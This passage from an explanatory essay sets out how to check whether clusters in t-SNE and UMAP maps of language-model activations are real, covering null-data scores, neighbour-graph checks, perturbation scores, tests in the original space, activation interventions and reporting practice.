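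For example, suppose that on the map a dot's four nearest dots are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units away, while its four nearest original neighbours are 2, 1, 3 and 8 units away. The correlation between the two lists of distances is 0.83. If the original neighbours were 8, 3, 1 and 2 units away instead, it would be −0.83. Adding a constant to every distance in a list doesn't change the correlation, so distances of 11, 12, 13 and 14 would give a correlation of 1 even though none of the original neighbours is close.

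scDEED creates the null data by shuffling each gene's values among the cells, independently of the other genes. For activations, the equivalent is to shuffle each coordinate's values among the tokens. scDEED then maps the shuffled data and calculates the same scores. A dot in the real map is dubious if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of the null scores, and trustworthy if it is at or above the 95th.

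Xia and colleagues tested a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal.

| Perplexity | Dubious cells | Trustworthy cells |
|---|---|---|
| 40, as published | 4.77% | 92.84% |
| 230, chosen by scDEED | 0.51% | 99.1% |

The published map split one type of neuron into two clusters, one of which consisted of dubious cells. The two clusters had almost indistinguishable gene activity, and they merged at a perplexity of 230. This is good evidence that the split was false.

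The larger perplexity also merged five neuron subtypes. Xia and colleagues defend this with a purity score, which averaged 0.768 for the separate subtypes and was 0.744 for the merged group. But scDEED compares neighbours across half the dataset, so it probably favours settings that preserve the broad arrangement over those that preserve small groups. Comparing smaller neighbourhoods would be a more relevant test for a patch of a few hundred tokens.

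"Trustworthy" also only means better than nearly all random placements. Comparing a structure with that of a Gaussian with matched covariance is a harder test than comparing it with data in which every entry was shuffled separately, because the Gaussian keeps the correlations between entries that shuffling destroys.

### Checking the neighbour graph before the layout

When an expected group is missing from a map or broken into pieces, the cause may be the neighbour graph or the layout. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates the two by scoring the graph before the map is drawn. Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall tests whether points that share a label are still connected after all links between different labels are removed. A stricter version requires direct links between those points.

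One test used three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into many small ones. At 5, the links connected all the points within each cluster. At 80, links between clusters had lowered precision to 0.92, and at 149 it was 0.37.

In a UMAP map of 19,029 nerve-fibre paths in the brain, one class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. The graph connected all members of the split class, so the layout had caused the split, and a second run with the same settings kept the class together. A larger class also appeared in pieces, but its recall was near zero. The graph caused that split because it had too few links to hold the class together.

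A researcher could use the same check on the hypothetical citations that broke into seven patches. The check needs labels, however, so it can't reveal a group that nobody has defined.

### Jumps in the map

Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing a point that was not in the data, which makes it hard to ask whether similar inputs get similar positions. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, supply such a rule. They add a point x, hold all the other dots still, and choose the position y that minimises the part of the loss involving x:

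f(x) = argmin_y L(y; x)

The rule assumes that one extra point hardly moves the others. Liu and colleagues call f the LOO-map, for "leave-one-out", and use it to follow a dot as its vector changes. They find two kinds of sudden jump, one that exaggerates the separation between clusters and one that creates false local structure.

A simplified calculation shows how the exaggeration arises. Let two clusters be single spots 20 units apart on the map, and let a new point have a share a of its affinity with the left one. If we ignore repulsion, its loss at a distance y from the left cluster is

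a log(1 + y²) + (1 − a) log(1 + (20 − y)²)

The best position is y = 0.05 when a = 0.51 and y = 19.95 when a = 0.49. A token almost exactly between the two groups therefore looks like a typical member of one of them, and a slight change in its vector moves it from one group to the other. If the attraction were quadratic, as in SNE, the token with a = 0.51 would land at y = 9.8, near the middle.

The false local structure appears when the perplexity is too low. The loss then has many local minima, and dots can settle in small clumps that do not correspond to groups in the data.

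Liu and colleagues detect the two problems with two scores for each point. The perturbation score is

max_e |f(x_i + λe) − f(x_i)|

where e runs over a few leading principal directions and λ is a moderate step. It is large for points that could easily have landed in another cluster. The singularity score is 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of L at the dot's position. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, λ_min is close to zero, and a tiny change in the vector can move the dot a long way.

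Liu and colleagues tested whether the perturbation score could find out-of-distribution points, meaning data of a different kind from the rest, and reported an AUROC of 0.75. This means that a random out-of-distribution point scores higher than a random ordinary point 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is useful for finding points to inspect, but too inaccurate to classify them automatically. Liu and colleagues also plot singularity scores against perplexity and choose a perplexity near the elbow, where the scores stop falling steeply.

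Both scores treat the rest of the map as fixed, so they can't show whether two whole clusters would swap places in another run. The assumption behind them can also fail. Bergam and colleagues merged two clusters by adding a single point, a change that the LOO-map assumes won't happen.

### Looking for the group without the map

Clustering the vectors and finding that the clusters differ does not show that the groups exist in the original space. If you split 1,000 points from a one-dimensional bell curve at its mean, the two halves have means about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and a t-test gives a t-value of about 42. That looks like overwhelming evidence of two groups, but the bell curve has none, and the points are densest at the cut.

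If two groups are separate, there should be fewer points between them than within them. One test is to find the direction from the centre of the other tokens to the centre of the proposed group, project tokens onto it, and look for a dip in density between the two. The projected tokens have to come from documents not used to choose the group or the direction, because when there are fewer tokens than entries per vector, some direction will almost always separate any two sets perfectly, even random ones. If the dip disappears in the held-out documents, the gap came from fitting the original sample.

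A related test is to train a simple classifier to recognise citations from the activations in one set of documents, then measure its accuracy on another set. High accuracy there shows that the activations contain the distinction, but not that a gap separates citations from other text, because a classifier can also divide a continuum accurately.

Clustering the original vectors is still useful, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend it over clustering the dots on a map. But agreement between the clusters and the map may be weak evidence for either. Chari and Pachter note that common software for cell data uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and UMAP, so a mistake in the graph would appear in both.

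Checking a claim against many linear projections of the data relies less on the neighbour graph. *dtour* (2026) describes a program that moves smoothly through pairs of principal components. In one dataset, a type of brain cell stayed in a single cluster throughout the tour, although UMAP had split it into two distant clusters. UMAP had also put blood cells in an isolated cluster, but the tour showed no comparable separation.

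The split cluster is probably an artefact, but the island is less clear. Suppose a small group differs from the rest by one standard deviation along each of 50 components. The centres of the two groups are then about seven standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed, a cut halfway between the centres misplaces only about 0.02% of the points in each. Yet on any two components, the centres are only 1.4 standard deviations apart and the groups overlap heavily. A tour can therefore miss a group that is really separate, so finding no gap is weaker evidence against the island than finding one would be for it.

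Other shapes need different tests. For a loop, de Bodt and colleagues suggest persistent homology, a method that detects holes in high-dimensional data. They consider it an open problem how users can reliably confirm clusters. If a strip seems to follow a quantity, such as the number of preceding spaces, the researcher can test whether the original vectors predict that quantity in new documents.

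### Changing the model's activations

A group can exist among the activations without affecting what the model does. The most direct test for an effect is to change the activations during a run and observe the output.

The direction for this intervention has to come from the original vectors, not from the map. Let u be the unit vector pointing from the average activation of comparable tokens to the average activation of citations, and let m be the average of u·h over the comparable tokens. Replacing each citation's activation h with

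h′ = h − (u·h − m)u

removes the average difference along u and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the model uses this difference, its predictions after citations should change. A researcher might predict beforehand that it will become worse at continuing case names and dates.

The experiment needs controls, since any large enough change will disrupt a model. Changes of the same size in random directions should affect citations less, and replacing u·h with another ordinary value should have little effect on other tokens. Conversely, adding the difference to ordinary tokens should make the model treat them more like citations.

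If nothing happens, the model may not use the difference at this layer, but it might also store the same information in other directions. For example, Braun and colleagues' feature map has a large region with no common theme, and the model probably doesn't use the direction behind it.

A successful intervention shows that the direction matters, but not that the model treats the tokens as a separate group. The researcher can test this by moving activations across the gap in small steps. A sudden change in the output near the gap would support a separate group, whereas a steady change would suggest that the model uses a continuous quantity and that the gap has no special role.

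### The dispute over using such maps

Chari and Pachter argue that t-SNE and UMAP maps distort data so badly that they are "counter-productive" even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the maps with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard score) was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. The loss was generally greater in larger datasets, though the datasets also differed in other ways.

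They also show how a map can lead to a wrong conclusion. Two methods for merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but in the UMAP maps one seemed to succeed and the other to fail. Their paper is best known for a program that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP.

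Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but reject the conclusion, because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures of neighbours and groups:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby dots have the same cell type | above 90% | below 62% |
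| The 10 nearest neighbours survive | 15–40% | below 5% |

The original studies defined the cell types by clustering, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated data with known groups and reached the same conclusion.

These results counter the elephant argument. They are also consistent with Chari and Pachter's figures, since a cell can lose most of its exact neighbours in a map and still be surrounded by cells of the same type. But the reply addresses only the elephant argument, not the misleading UMAP maps of merged datasets.

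Lause and colleagues agree with Chari and Pachter that the maps distort distances. They also advise against using the maps for quantitative analysis and say that researchers should check any finding against the original data. The two sides still disagree about whether the maps are worth using to form hypotheses. Chari and Pachter object that users have to explore the method and the data at the same time, without knowing which features are distortions, and can adjust the settings until the picture matches their expectations.

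The spacing fin on the map of susceptibilities is a reason to explore with maps, because UMAP revealed it first and calculations on the original vectors then supported it. But one success doesn't show how often maps mislead researchers, and neither paper reports how many hypotheses from maps survive later tests. The case for exploration seems stronger for activations, where a follow-up test is often easy to run. Whatever the data, there is a strong case against treating the map itself as evidence.

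Researchers also disagree about whether to publish the maps. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but warns that it easily misleads people who don't understand how it works. De Bodt and colleagues, including Kobak, think publishing maps makes research more transparent, because readers can look for problems themselves.

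### What a paper should report

De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the software version and all settings used, listing the other settings tried, and including some of the maps those produced. If the map is important to the argument, they also recommend reporting a quality measure, such as the share of neighbours preserved. Researchers should disclose when a later analysis began with something they saw on a map.

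A paper about activations should also report:

- the model and layer, the sources of the text, and the numbers of documents and of tokens per document
- any rescaling or PCA before mapping, the distance measure and the starting layout
- the perplexity or n_neighbors, both as a number and as a share of n
- the agreement between maps of separate documents at several sample sizes, with the same measurements on null data
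- the test in the original space, and whether it used new documents
- the intervention and its controls, or a statement that nobody has tested whether the model uses the structure

The claim should go no further than the tests support. In the hypothetical example, the researcher could write that citations stayed together on maps of 10,000 to 160,000 tokens at both perplexity settings, but that at a perplexity of 30 the number of patches depended on the sample size. The researcher could add that the experiment did not test whether the model uses the distinction.
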